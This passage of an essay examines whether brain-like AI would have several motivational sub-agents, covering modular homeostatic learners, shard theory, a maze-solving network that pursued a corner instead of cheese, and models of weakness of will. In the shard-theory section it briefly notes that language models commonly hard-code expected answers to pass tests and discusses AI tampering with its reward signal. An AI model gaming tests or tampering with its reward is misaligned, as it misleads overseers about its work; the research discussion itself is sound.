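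Separate learners might also have an easier problem to solve. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that the computation in standard reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of variables the learner has to consider. If each need has ten possible levels, four needs have 10,000 combinations and eight have 100 million, but a learner concerned only with food could consider just ten levels. In the 2022 experiment, however, every module received the levels of all four needs and the full view of the grid, so each started with the full problem and had to learn what it could ignore.

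In the test with the fixed level, the reward formula itself put the single network at a disadvantage. Its reward was the fall in

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each *d* is one level's distance from its set point, whereas each module's reward was the fall in its own d². With the fourth level fixed at 20, d₄ was 15, and 15⁴ is 50,625. Next to a number that large, changes in the other needs hardly register. Reducing another deficit from 2 to 1 has a reward of 3 when everything else is satisfied, but with the fourth level fixed the reward falls to about 0.03. A module's reward for the same improvement stays at 3.

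The single network may therefore have lost control of the other needs because its reward for looking after them had almost disappeared. A single reward does not have to cause this problem. If the network had received the plain sum of the four modules' rewards, the fixed level would have cancelled out, and any remaining difference would have come from the networks.

Adding up values also has a weakness that the grid was unlikely to reveal. Suppose an agent stands between two doors. One leads to food worth 10 and the other to water worth 10, and going through either permanently locks the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single learner values going through either door at 10 and waiting one step at 9, so it goes through a door.

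The food network assigns a value of 10 to the food door, 0 to the water door and 9 to waiting, because networks of this kind estimate values as though they alone would control every later move. The water network assigns the same values with the doors reversed. The modular agent adds the two networks' values, which gives 10 for each door and 18 for waiting, so it waits. The totals stay the same at each later step, so it never eats or drinks.

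In the 2022 grid, nothing ran out and no choice ruled out another. Dulberg and colleagues acknowledge that separate modules create a coordination problem, and they suggest that another learner could adjust how much weight each module gets. Mahajan's Oxford thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (2025), describes a different problem, which is that agents that combine several value functions to explore safely face a trade-off between staying safe and learning efficiently.

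### Stronger single learners

The deep Q-network is a fairly simple learner, so a more capable one might close the gap. Yoshida and colleagues describe homeostatic learners that take in images, control simulated bodies with continuous movements, and run on real robots. In one simulation, the agent learned to move its whole body as a side effect of regulating its internal state, which required reaching food. These tasks are much harder than finding four resources on a small grid, and the learners handled them without a separate module for each need.

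Other researchers have deliberately used a single learner. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), one agent learns where two resources are in an unfamiliar environment. The designers contrast this agent with Dulberg's modules and say they kept a single agent to imitate an autonomous animal. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* also treats regulating the body as maximizing one discounted sum of rewards.

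These studies show that one learner can balance several needs, but they do not show that it does so as well as a modular learner would in the same environment. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues list the 2023 paper among the works of outstanding interest and say its results suggest that separate sub-agents improve efficiency in complex environments. This is a brief judgment on published results, and the review does not compare the designs itself.

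*Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* describes a simulated neural circuit in which drives also compete, but directly and without separate learners. The researchers shrank the region with the best temperature until it was a thin strip near one edge of the environment. Over 50 runs, the agent followed this region closely, with a correlation of 0.96 between its position and the location of the temperature gradient, and it did not neglect its other needs. A brain might resolve conflicts between hunger and cold similarly and still have a single system that learns from reward.

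A fairer comparison would test several designs in the same environments and tune each one separately. One design would be a single network that predicts a separate value for each need. If it matched the four modules, their advantage would come from learning about each need separately. If an ensemble trained on one shared reward matched them, the advantage would come from having several learners.

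In all these models, the designers chose the number of learners. Dulberg and colleagues built both a single agent and a set of four competing sub-agents for the same four needs. So a brain or an AI with many innate drives could have a sub-agent for each drive, but it does not have to.

*Selection processes for subagents*, an AI safety forum post, discusses what kinds of training might produce sub-agents that no one designed. It cites humans as a reason to think this can happen, since people's preferences can look more like those of several agents with different aims than those of a single utility maximizer. But such behavior is weak evidence about internal structure, because the rat with deficits of 3 and 4 goes for water in the morning and food in the afternoon with only one learner and one reward.

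## How learned motivations become tied to contexts

People come to want things that nobody specified, unlike the simulated animals with several needs, whose designers decided what each learner was for. The third premise in the argument about brain-like AI is that these learned motivations stay tied to the situations in which they formed. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, is an attempt to explain why they would. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the theory's central claim that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that form through reward. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

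### From a reward to a shard

The overview *Shard Theory* illustrates the process with a baby and a lollipop. Like Byrnes, it assumes crude innate circuits that respond to sugar and a cortex that has not learned anything yet, so the baby's first movements are random apart from a few reflexes. Eventually a lollipop ends up in his mouth, and the sugar triggers a reward.

His brain then has to work out which of its recent activities led to the sugar, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. The genes can supply only a simple rule for this. The overview's example is to strengthen everything the cortex was doing in the last 30 seconds, except what it was already doing before that. Such a rule would strengthen the activity that turned the sight of a red disk into a reach, but also a stray kick of the leg. Because kicking doesn't reliably lead to sugar, the kick gains little over many lollipops,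 while the reaching becomes stronger.

From then on, a red disk in the middle of the baby's view tends to make him reach, while other sights don't. This is a very simple shard. Shards can also link up. If crying brings an adult close enough for the baby to see the lollipop, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, giving him a sequence that can start in more situations. After years of this, some shards are elaborate enough to plan using the child's world model.

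Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as "bidding" on what to do. A shard for juice favors plans that have led to juice before, or that should lead to it according to the child's world model. Shard theory has no agreed mathematics, but a simple version of bidding would give each plan *p* a score:

score(p) = Σ aₖ(c) · bₖ(p)

Here aₖ(c) is how active shard *k* is in the current context *c*, and bₖ(p) is how strongly it favors the plan. Suppose a child's juice shard favors going to the fridge by 4, and her company shard favors sitting on her grandmother's lap by 5. In the kitchen, where the juice shard's activity is 1 and the company shard's is 0.3, the fridge wins 4 to 1.5. On the sofa, where their activities are 0.2 and 1, the lap wins 5 to 0.8. How strongly each shard favors its plan is the same in both places.

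Something like this happens in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Different regions of its pallium, the structure from which the mammalian cortex evolved, each control one kind of behavior, such as fleeing or tracking prey. Each region sends the striatum a signal whose strength depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state. The striatum and neighboring structures suppress every behavior and release the one with the strongest signal. This shows that a brain can choose by something like bidding, but it doesn't show that people's learned motivations compete in the same way.

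### From the first pouch to the office kitchen

The child with the juice pouch shows how a shard might develop over a lifetime. At first she reaches only for pouches she can see. Later she learns where pouches are kept and which grandparent to ask. Each success adds situations that can make her want one, such as hearing the fridge door or seeing her grandmother arrive.

Her afternoons with her grandmother also reward her with company. In CHAI's example of a social shard, a friend's smile activates a person's reward circuits. The brain credits the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, and a shard for friendship begins to form. At school the child shares her juice with a friend, which strengthens both shards. As a teenager she buys sweet drinks with her teammates after practice.

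At thirty, she walks to the office kitchen at three o'clock and takes a sweet drink from the machine, whether or not she is thirsty. The hour, her tiredness and the sound of people talking resemble the situations in which she has enjoyed such drinks for 25 years. On a Sunday at home, she may not think of it. If the machine is empty, she might walk to the shop, so the shard includes some planning as well as habit. Much of this is familiar from the psychology of conditioning, but according to shard theory, the things people regard as their values also form in this way.

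### Why reward need not become the goal

Shard theory resolves de Font Reaulx's puzzle by dropping one of its two requirements, that reward be people's ultimate goal. In this theory, what people pursue depends on which of their thoughts reward has strengthened.

Turner illustrates this with someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. Just before the first bite, the person has been thinking that it will be fun to see the friends, that the shop is nearby and that it is time to take out a wallet. The taste of the pizza strengthens those thoughts. It would strengthen the thought "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" only if that thought had also been on the person's mind. Someone who often thinks that way could come to care about reward for its own sake, and Turner thinks some people do. But he expects other goals to form first and to stay stronger.

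Some standard theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that certain learning methods will find the best policy for a given reward. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the best policy would be to travel there and take it. Turner answers that the theorems assume the learner tries every action, and a real learner that did so would soon die. *Shard Theory* adds that people avoid heroin because they foresee that a habit would crowd out everything else they care about. It compares this to someone who turns down a prestigious law school because she dislikes her own egotism and expects the school to reward it.

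Another argument for the opposite view is that training favors agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training just as strongly favors anything that goes along with reward. If the only red object in the environment is the one that brings reward, training also favors agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for fitness but produced animals that want food and water.

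Turner's argument is weaker for brain-like AI than for the systems he analyzed, which learn by strengthening successful actions and don't plan. He accepts that AIXI, which plans explicitly to maximize reward, would pursue reward. Byrnes's brain-like AI also plans, but it judges plans by a learned value estimate, so it lies somewhere between these cases. Some critics say the argument doesn't apply to humans or language models.

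In 2025 Turner said he thought it more likely than he had in 2022 that an AI would pursue reward itself, although he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't cause this. A baby gets rewards long before knowing what a reward is, but a language model has read about rewards before its reinforcement learning starts, so the training could strengthen its thoughts about reward. Models commonly write the expected answers into their code to pass a test, but Turner doesn't count this as pursuing reward. Such a model has found an unintended way to do the task, which doesn't by itself show that it cares about the reward.

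### One reward is enough

Nothing in this account requires more than one drive. Suppose the child's expectation of juice is the sum of a weight for each cue that is present:

V = w_pouch + w_fridge + w_grandmother + w_nap

All the weights start at 0, and after each sip, the weight of every cue that was present changes by the same fraction of the error r − V. If she always drinks juice in the kitchen with her grandmother after a nap, V rises to 1, and each weight ends up at 0.25. If she then sees a pouch in the park, with no fridge, grandmother or nap, she expects only 0.25, although the juice would taste just as good. Her wish for juice is tied to the kitchen even though sugar is the only reward.

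If she also often drinks juice in the park, where the pouch is the only cue, the pouch's weight rises to 1 and the others fall to 0. She then wants juice wherever she sees a pouch. Context-binding therefore depends on how varied the learner's experience is. This makes the third premise less certain for AI, because developers can train a system in a very wide range of situations.

Having many drives does make a difference, partly because hunger and loneliness are themselves part of the context. A wish for food can therefore depend on the state of the body as well as the room. Many drives also make it harder for a single goal to cover every reward. If sugar were the child's only reward, she could come to want "sweet things" everywhere, because all her rewards would have been sweet. No ordinary idea covers sugar, water, warmth and company. The idea of reward itself would, but Turner's argument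 gives some reason to doubt that it would become her main goal. No experiment has yet isolated this effect of having many drives.

### Genes, plans and categories

Pope and Turner say that values are not "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives". Critics object that twin and DNA studies find that genes influence people's values, including political attitudes. Turner answers that mathematical ability is also heritable, although evolution is very unlikely to have built in algebra. Genes may affect how fast a brain region learns or how it is initially wired. They may also make some drives stronger in one person than in another, much as Cannell suggested in the debate about status.

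This reply works, but it makes the theory hard to test with heritability, since almost any result would fit. Pope and Turner, like Byrnes, argue that genes cannot point to a learned concept. Critics also object that the same argument would imply that genes cannot build hearts or spines, but the growth of a spine does not depend on what a child learns.

The third premise concerns whether values stay tied to contexts. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values of AI agents, points out that psychologists typically define values as goals that hold *across* situations. It gives particular attention to Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle where neighboring values go well together and opposite ones, such as openness to change and conservation, conflict. If people's values have this structure, it seems unlikely to come from many separate heuristics. A shard theorist could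 reply that people have similar drives and face similar trade-offs, and that a child who earns approval for honesty at home, at school and later at work can become honest in general. On this view, a value that holds across situations is a shard that formed in many of them.

Sudden changes of behavior are harder for shard theory to explain. A philosophical argument can persuade a lifelong meat eater to give up pork, and a religious conversion can change a person's whole way of life. If shards that had grown over decades bid for control of people's choices, they should usually win, and change should be slow. Neuroscientists also distinguish a brain network that draws attention to striking things, including those made striking by past reward, from one that directs attention according to a person's current goals. Shard theory describes the first kind of influence much better than the second.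 People also base many long-term plans on what others tell them, without having received any relevant reward themselves.

The usual reply is that a plan succeeds only if some shard supports it. The woman in the office might give up sweet drinks after reading a leaflet at the dentist's, but only because she already cared about her teeth or the dentist's opinion. This is plausible in most cases, but less so when an argument seems to give someone an entirely new concern. A theorist can also always find a suitable shard after the fact. Turner maintains that the theory still constrains what one should expect, because a shard becomes active only in contexts like those in which it formed. In a well-known series of experiments, an authoritative man in a lab coat got people to follow cruel orders, and nobody would expect a bright blue painting to have the same effect. Most disputed cases are less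 clear. Whether a person's planning eventually absorbs the heuristics altogether is a question about reflection, the subject of the fourth premise.

*Shard Theory* acknowledges that it has difficulty explaining why older people are better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new reward or punishment. In this theory, innate circuits assign credit, and they don't become wiser with age. The overview suggests that shards might train themselves by influencing which memories and thoughts a person dwells on, but it says this is not much of an explanation.

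The idea of "similar contexts" faces a philosophical objection. How far a shard extends depends on which situations the learner treats as alike. In reinforcement learning, the set of situations a learner can tell apart is its *state space*. In principle, an agent could use its existing values and expectations about the world to work out which distinctions are worth drawing, and its state space would then reflect only what it already valued. The objection is that people don't meet the conditions for this. Several independent sources shape their state spaces, so how they divide up the world is part of what makes them value things. For instance, a child who learns to sort food into meals and treats could want juice on different occasions from a child who doesn't, even after the same number of sips.

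The overview of shard theory assumes that the cortex also learns by predicting what it will sense next, which would shape its categories without any reward. If so, a complete record of someone's rewards would not be enough to predict what that person will want.

### Cheese and the top-right corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested some of these ideas in an artificial agent. Turner proposed and supervised the project, and says he would not have tried it without shard theory. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent, a neural network with 3.5 million parameters, to find cheese in mazes. Its input was an image of the maze, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching the cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese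 and going to the top right worked equally well.

The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The network went to the cheese in some mazes, ignored it and headed for the top-right corner in others, and occasionally did neither. The researchers analyzed 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short.

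The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most informative. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9 percent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one point. This fits shard theory, because a maze with cheese near the corner looks more like the training mazes. The network also learned to pursue two things from a single source of reward. So the experiment supports the third premise, but it suggests that an agent can acquire several goals without several drives.

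An agent with one consistent ranking could also go to different places in different mazes. Suppose it values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 6, can have only one of them, and multiplies each value by 0.9 for each step needed to get there. If the corner is 4 steps away, it is worth about 3.9. The agent then goes to the cheese when the cheese is 3 steps away and worth about 7.3, but to the corner when the cheese is 12 steps away and worth about 2.8.

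Two results count against this explanation. The distance to the corner should affect the choices of an agent of this kind, but that distance alone predicted the network's choices no better than always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese should not matter, because the agent can't walk through walls. Yet the network was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the number of steps was the same, as though seeing nearby cheese activated the goal. This second result is less secure, because Mini and colleagues are more cautious about it than about the effect of steps, and among 13 networks with different training regions, the straight-line effect was absent in three and reversed in one.

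They also examined 128 grids of numbers, 32,768 numbers in all, about halfway through the network. In 11 of the grids, the high values followed the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these 11 grids with the ones from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting a single number in one of the grids to 5.5 often made the network walk to the matching spot and ignore the real cheese.

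This control was only partial. It worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and moving the actual cheese was more effective than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The effect was much smaller when measured as the average change in the network's move probabilities. That change was 1.26 percent when the researchers swapped in grids from mazes with cheese in a random place and 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

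In another test, Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the network's activity with and without the cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference in 100 mazes made the network much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference computed for the corner drew the network there, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Subtracting the cheese difference and adding the corner difference at the same time produced both effects, so the two goals seem to depend on at least partly separate activity.

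It is less clear that the researchers changed what the network was pursuing. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, so the network may have been just as drawn to cheese as before but unable to detect it. The experiment also examined a network that had already been trained and had no competing drives, so it reveals little about how the network's goals formed. In 2026, *Agent-ValueBench* still described the values of autonomous agents as largely unexplored.

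### What would refute shard theory

*Shard Theory* sets itself a demanding standard, which is to predict, before training, which values a given schedule of rewards will produce. It names two rival ideas. One is that an agent ends up with a single goal, picked more or less at random from whatever accompanied reward in training. The other is that agents always pursue reward itself. To compare the three, researchers could train many copies of a network with the same reward but vary where and when it occurs. It would count against shard theory if copies with the same schedule ended up with unrelated goals, or if the schedule made no difference.

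Langosco's group trained 15 maze networks, with training regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. The two with the smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the 5-by-5 corner, but the others did. This limited result is consistent with the idea that wider experience makes a motivation less dependent on context, but nobody had published that prediction for these networks before they were trained.

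Turner has said what would prove him wrong about reward. An AI would have to choose extra reward over finishing its task more than 70 percent of the time across varied situations. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal, and do all this after ordinary training, without instructions to seek reward. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function, but Claude almost never did. This is evidence against the idea that agents always pursue reward, but it doesn't show that Claude's motivations are shards.

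In people, the strongest evidence against the theory would be a lasting new motivation that appears in every part of someone's life at once, without any support from their past rewards. Some religious conversions look like this from the outside. To find out whether any of them are, researchers would have to record what people cared about, and in which situations, before they converted.

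## Weakness of will and the idea of multiple selves

Suppose the woman who buys a sweet drink at the office every afternoon decides, after a visit to the dentist, to stop. The next afternoon she stands at the vending machine thinking she ought to walk away, and presses the button. Philosophers call this *akrasia* (Greek for lack of self-control), which means acting freely and on purpose against one's own better judgment. People often explain it by saying that she has more than one self and the wrong one won. If that were right, an AI with many drives might be several agents sharing one machine.

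Akrasia in this strict sense requires a conflict at a single moment. If the woman had decided at the machine that one more can would do no harm, she would have changed her mind and acted on her new judgment. The philosopher Richard Holton thought that weakness of will, in the ordinary sense, means abandoning a resolution in this way. According to *What in the world is weakness of will?*, he regarded the idea of acting against one's best judgment as a philosophers' invention. Alfred Mele used surveys to challenge him, and Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that Holton later grew less sure. Whichever usage is right, a preference that changes between Monday and Tuesday is easier to explain without a second self than a conflict at one moment is.

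### Plato and Davidson

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that akrasia, or weakness of will, happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* quotes his claim that no one who knows or believes a better course is open to him will continue with the worse one. Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* describes the puzzle as two claims that cannot both be true. The first is that people who try to do anything will try to do what they judge better, if they believe they are free to do it. The second is that people sometimes try to do something else.

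Plato gave a different account in the *Republic*. He starts from the principle that one thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and toward the same object. A man who stands still while waving his arms is no exception, because one part of him is at rest and another is moving. When a thirsty man refuses to drink, something in him pulls him toward the water and something holds him back, so Plato concludes that these are two different things, which he calls appetite and reason.

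Plato adds a third part of the soul, spirit, which is the source of anger. Roelofs's *You are both one self and many selves* recounts his example of Leontius, who is disgusted by a pile of corpses but also wants to look at them. He finally looks, shouting angrily at his own eyes. Since his anger opposes his appetite, the two can't be the same thing.

Plato's argument shows at most that some parts of a person push in opposite directions, and those parts need not be agents. One population of neurons in a mouse's subfornical organ makes the mouse drink and another makes it stop, but neither has beliefs, plans or a view of what is best. Appetite would have to do more than push a person toward something to count as a second self.

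Whether inner conflict is evidence of multiple selves depends on what a self is. Roelofs distinguishes a *persona*, such as a personality or set of values that emerges from mental life, from a *substrate*, which underlies mental life and makes it possible. Several personas could conflict within one substrate, so an argument like Plato's is much more convincing if selves are personas.

Donald Davidson, in his 1970 essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?", tried to show that akrasia involves no contradiction. On his account, the woman makes a conditional judgment that, given all her reasons, walking away is better, and an unconditional, or "all-out", judgment that buying the drink is better. These are consistent, much as one can accept that dark clouds make rain likely and still believe, on other grounds, that it will stay dry. Her mistake is to break the principle of continence, the rational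 requirement to act on the judgment that takes all one's reasons into account.

Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers deny that she makes the second judgment at all. David Pears and Michael Bratman thought people sometimes act against an all-out judgment. The woman may think, without qualification, that buying the drink is a bad idea, and buy it anyway. If she does, Davidson has described something milder than the case that puzzled Socrates.

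Davidson's account of weakness of will needs only one agent, who has many reasons and fails to act on the balance of them. He later argued that irrationality does require the mind to have partly independent parts, but he denied that each part has to be a little agent, so neither account requires multiple selves.

### One valuer and a curved discount

Philosophers rely on examples, but economists and psychologists can measure something close to a broken resolution. They offer people a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, and then move both dates. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, argues that people and animals discount delay *hyperbolically*. In its simplest form, a reward of size A that is D days away has the value

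A / (1 + D)

Suppose a person values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. Offered 50 today or 100 in five days, this person takes the 50, because the 100 is worth only 100/6, or about 16.7. Ten days earlier, the person preferred to wait for the 100, which was then worth 100/16, or about 6.3, while the 50 was worth 50/11, or about 4.5. The two values are equal, at 10 each, four days before the smaller reward arrives. The person's preference reverses on that day, although the rule is the same and only the date has changed.

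An *exponential* discounter, who multiplies value by a fixed factor for each day of delay, never reverses in this way. If the factor is 0.9, the 100 is worth about 59 when the 50 is available at once. Ten days earlier, the 100 was worth about 20.6 and the 50 about 17.4, which is the same proportion. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) credits the economist Robert Strotz with the general result that only exponential discounting keeps a person to the original plan.

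According to Glimcher, Kable and Louie, in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, standard theory predicts exponential discounting for any single maximizing agent. Someone who discounts in another way may therefore still be a single agent who isn't maximizing. The person in the example is a single valuer whose ranking is not consistent over time.

A person who values rewards this way has a reason to restrict their future choices. Ten days before the 50 is available, it is worth 4.5 to them, the same as a reward of about 73 that arrives in 15 days. They would therefore rather sign a binding contract for, say, 80 on the later date than stay free to choose between 50 and 100 and end up taking the 50.

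One valuer can also learn restraint without a contract, through what Ainslie calls a private side bet. Suppose someone chooses every week between 60 today and 100 tomorrow. Considered alone, today's 60 is more attractive, because tomorrow's 100 is worth only 50 now. But the person may come to see today's choice as setting the pattern for later weeks. Over seven weekly choices, always waiting is worth about 80.0 and always taking the smaller reward about 79.4. With only six choices, taking the smaller reward is still worth more. The bet works only if the person believes that one lapse makes further lapses likely.

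Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, lists "intertemporal bargaining" and "self as population" among his key words. So the language of many selves appears even in a theory with a single rule for valuing rewards. These selves are the same person on different days, though, and don't have to exist side by side in the brain.

Some evidence for this kind of curve comes from monkeys. *Prefrontal and Striatal Activity Related to Values of Objects and Locations* compared the two formulas using choices between a small reward and a larger, later one. Hyperbolic curves fitted better than exponential ones in 72, 64 and 94 percent of sessions for the three animals. This also suggests that the curve doesn't come from an inner dialogue unique to humans.

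### Shifting weights

Many broken resolutions have little to do with dates. Shefrin and Thaler describe someone who always orders too much at restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. If he phoned in his order at three in the afternoon, he would choose the right amount.

The economist George Loewenstein has emphasized bodily states of this kind, such as hunger, pain and craving. His idea fits a summed reward in which the weight on each drive can change. Suppose a small dish gives 2 units of food pleasure and no discomfort, and a large dish gives 4 units of food pleasure and 3 of discomfort. At three o'clock, when hunger has a weight of 1, the small dish is worth 2 and the large one 4 − 3 = 1. At the table, when hunger has a weight of 2, the small dish is worth 4 and the large one 8 − 3 = 5. The diner's preference reverses even though there is only one valuer and no discounting.

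Drug craving has a similar effect. In 2002, L. A. Giordano and colleagues reported that people addicted to heroin discounted delayed heroin more steeply just before a dose of a substitute drug than just after it. They also discounted delayed money more steeply before the dose. A higher weight on heroin would explain the second result only if they wanted the money to buy heroin. Otherwise, craving must make people more impatient in general, not just increase the weight on heroin.

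### The planner and the doers

Shefrin and Thaler thought both kinds of explanation left something out. A man might prefer fish at three in the afternoon, when he shops for dinner, and meat at dinnertime. Knowing that his preference will change gives him no reason to buy fish. He would bind himself only if he thought his afternoon preference was the right one, as the restaurant customer does. Shefrin and Thaler concluded that self-control requires a conflict within the person, not merely a change in preference over time.

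Their answer was the planner-doer model, which Thaler and Shefrin (1981) published in a journal under the same title. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) described it as one of the contributions behind Richard Thaler's Nobel Prize. The model divides a life into periods, each with its own *doer*, who controls spending in that period and cares about nothing else. A single *planner* cares about the satisfaction of all the doers.

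Suppose the person earns 10 a year for three years and can borrow without interest. The doer in the first year borrows the next two years' income and spends all 30, leaving nothing for later. The planner can make the doer feel guilty about spending, but guilt also makes purchases less enjoyable. Or the planner can impose a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, which limits the doer to 10 without reducing the enjoyment of what is bought. However, a rule is less flexible and is a nuisance in an emergency.

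The model explains behavior that would make no sense for a consumer with consistent preferences, who can never gain by having fewer options. For many years, people put money into Christmas savings clubs that paid no interest. Some students turn down subsidized loans at 3 percent, although they could make a sure profit by putting the money in a savings account. College basketball players have asked professional teams for a $10,000 bonus payable as soon as they graduate, which gives them a nearer reward for finishing their studies. Some alcoholics take a drug that makes them sick as soon as they drink.

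But the hyperbolic valuer would also do many of these things. The fish and meat example is a good objection to the bare idea that preferences change, but a weaker one to Ainslie's account. His valuer prefers the 100 until four days before the smaller reward, and on the day the 100 would have arrived, would again rather have it than nothing. A person could reasonably side with the preference that lasts longer, without a separate planner to approve it. Shefrin and Thaler take from Donald McIntosh, a writer on the psychology of rational action, the claim that self-control is paradoxical unless the mind contains several partly independent sources of energy. The private side bet counts against this claim too.

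Shefrin and Thaler assume only that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences. They compare this to a bank owner who knows which loans he would approve but has to rely on an employee with different incentives. Their evidence doesn't require the planner to be a distinct part of the brain.

| Model | When preferences reverse | Regret | Precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valuer, hyperbolic discounting | When the smaller reward gets close | Later, once the larger reward would have arrived | Attractive while both rewards are distant |
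| One valuer, shifting drive weights | When the state of the body changes, at any distance | After the hunger or craving has passed | Attractive if the person foresees the change and trusts the calmer judgment |
| Planner and doers | When the planner's control fails | Possibly during the act, because the planner still disapproves | Always attractive to the planner |

An experimenter could distinguish the first two models by changing the dates while keeping hunger constant, then changing hunger while keeping the dates constant. The planner-doer model is harder to test because it allows for both results. It best matches Leontius because it distinctively predicts that people disapprove of an action while they are doing it. But a single valuer can have mixed reactions too, because the weighted sum that makes the large dish win still includes the discomfort as a minus, and the diner may be aware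 of the discomfort.

### Two systems in the scanner

Brain imaging seemed to offer a direct test. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended an experiment with money that McClure's group had published in 2004. In that earlier experiment, 14 people in a scanner chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the delays from none to six weeks, with at least two weeks between the two options. Each person received one of their chosen rewards, picked at random, so their choices had real consequences.

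The group used a formula in which a reward *u* is worth *u* if it is available now and

βδᵗu

after a delay of *t*. The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting, and β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. With β = 0.4 and δ = 0.99 per day, 50 now beats 100 in five days, by 50 to 38. Ten days earlier the 100 wins by about 34 to 18. McClure's group proposed that the two factors come from two neural systems. On this view the limbic system, a set of regions that receive a lot of dopamine, supplies the extra attraction of immediate rewards, and the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, evaluates rewards at any distance.

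The scans fitted this prediction. The ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and other regions linked to reward were more active when people could have money that day than when the earliest payment was two weeks or a month away. Lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were active during every choice, and more so during hard ones. When people turned down same-day money for the larger sum, the lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were more active than the reward regions. When people took the earlier sum, the two sets of regions were about equally active. The 2007 experiments tested thirsty people, with fruit juice or water as the reward and delays of minutes.

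The 2004 result has a simpler possible explanation. Most people value money today more than the same amount in a month, so a region that tracks value should be more active when money is available today. McClure's group tried to remove this effect statistically and found that the regions were still more active when money was available immediately. But their correction assumed that value falls at a constant rate, with a best fit of 7.5 percent a week. If value falls fastest at the start, the correction would have left in some of the extra value of immediate money.

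Kable and Glimcher (2007) separated value from immediacy in a different way, by having ten people choose between a fixed immediate sum and a delayed sum whose size and date varied from trial to trial. They used each person's choices to work out how much each delayed sum was worth to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this value. Activity in a system that responded only to immediate rewards shouldn't have varied this way, because the immediate sum was the same every time.

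Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, proposed that a few such regions serve as a final common pathway for choice. This is close to the idea of a common currency, and the same doubt about brain scans applies. They also found that value falls hyperbolically with the delay after the soonest available reward, instead of the delay from today, which is a problem for Ainslie's example. On this rule, the 50 counts as undelayed even when it is ten days away, so it beats the 100 by 50 to 16.7 on every day, and the preference never reverses.

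Oddly, the rule implies that adding a single coin, available today, to the options would make the delays 10 and 15 days again, so the 100 would beat the 50. Glimcher and colleagues tested 10 people, who each made 576 to 720 choices, and concluded that the behavior departs from both standard theory and models of inner conflict. A study of 10 people choosing sums of money is not enough to show that reversals are rare in ordinary life, where people do pay to restrict their own choices. But the result suggests that many everyday reversals come from hunger, craving or nearby temptations and not from a hyperbolic curve alone.

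More recent work favors a single value signal over separate patient and impulsive systems. *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 80 imaging studies, with 3,235 participants in total, found activity in the same places. Of the 24 studies that looked for regions tracking value, 62.5 percent had a peak within 10 millimeters of one spot in the striatum. Studies comparing choices of the sooner reward with choices of the later one agreed much less. Sooner choices were linked only to one small cluster, outside the expected reward regions. Later choices were linked to a visual area and the motor cortex, and most of the studies behind the motor result had people choose the later reward with the right middle finger.

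The published null results point the same way. Lakhani and colleagues found 20 studies with no significant result for the sooner choice and 15 with none for the later choice, but only two with none for value. They did find a reliable response to the presence of an immediate reward, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, though only nine studies had tested for it. McClure's group had predicted this response, but a single value signal would produce it too. Kable worked on the meta-analysis, so it isn't an independent test of his theory, but it was preregistered, and its results held up with a second statistical method and without the studies of patients.

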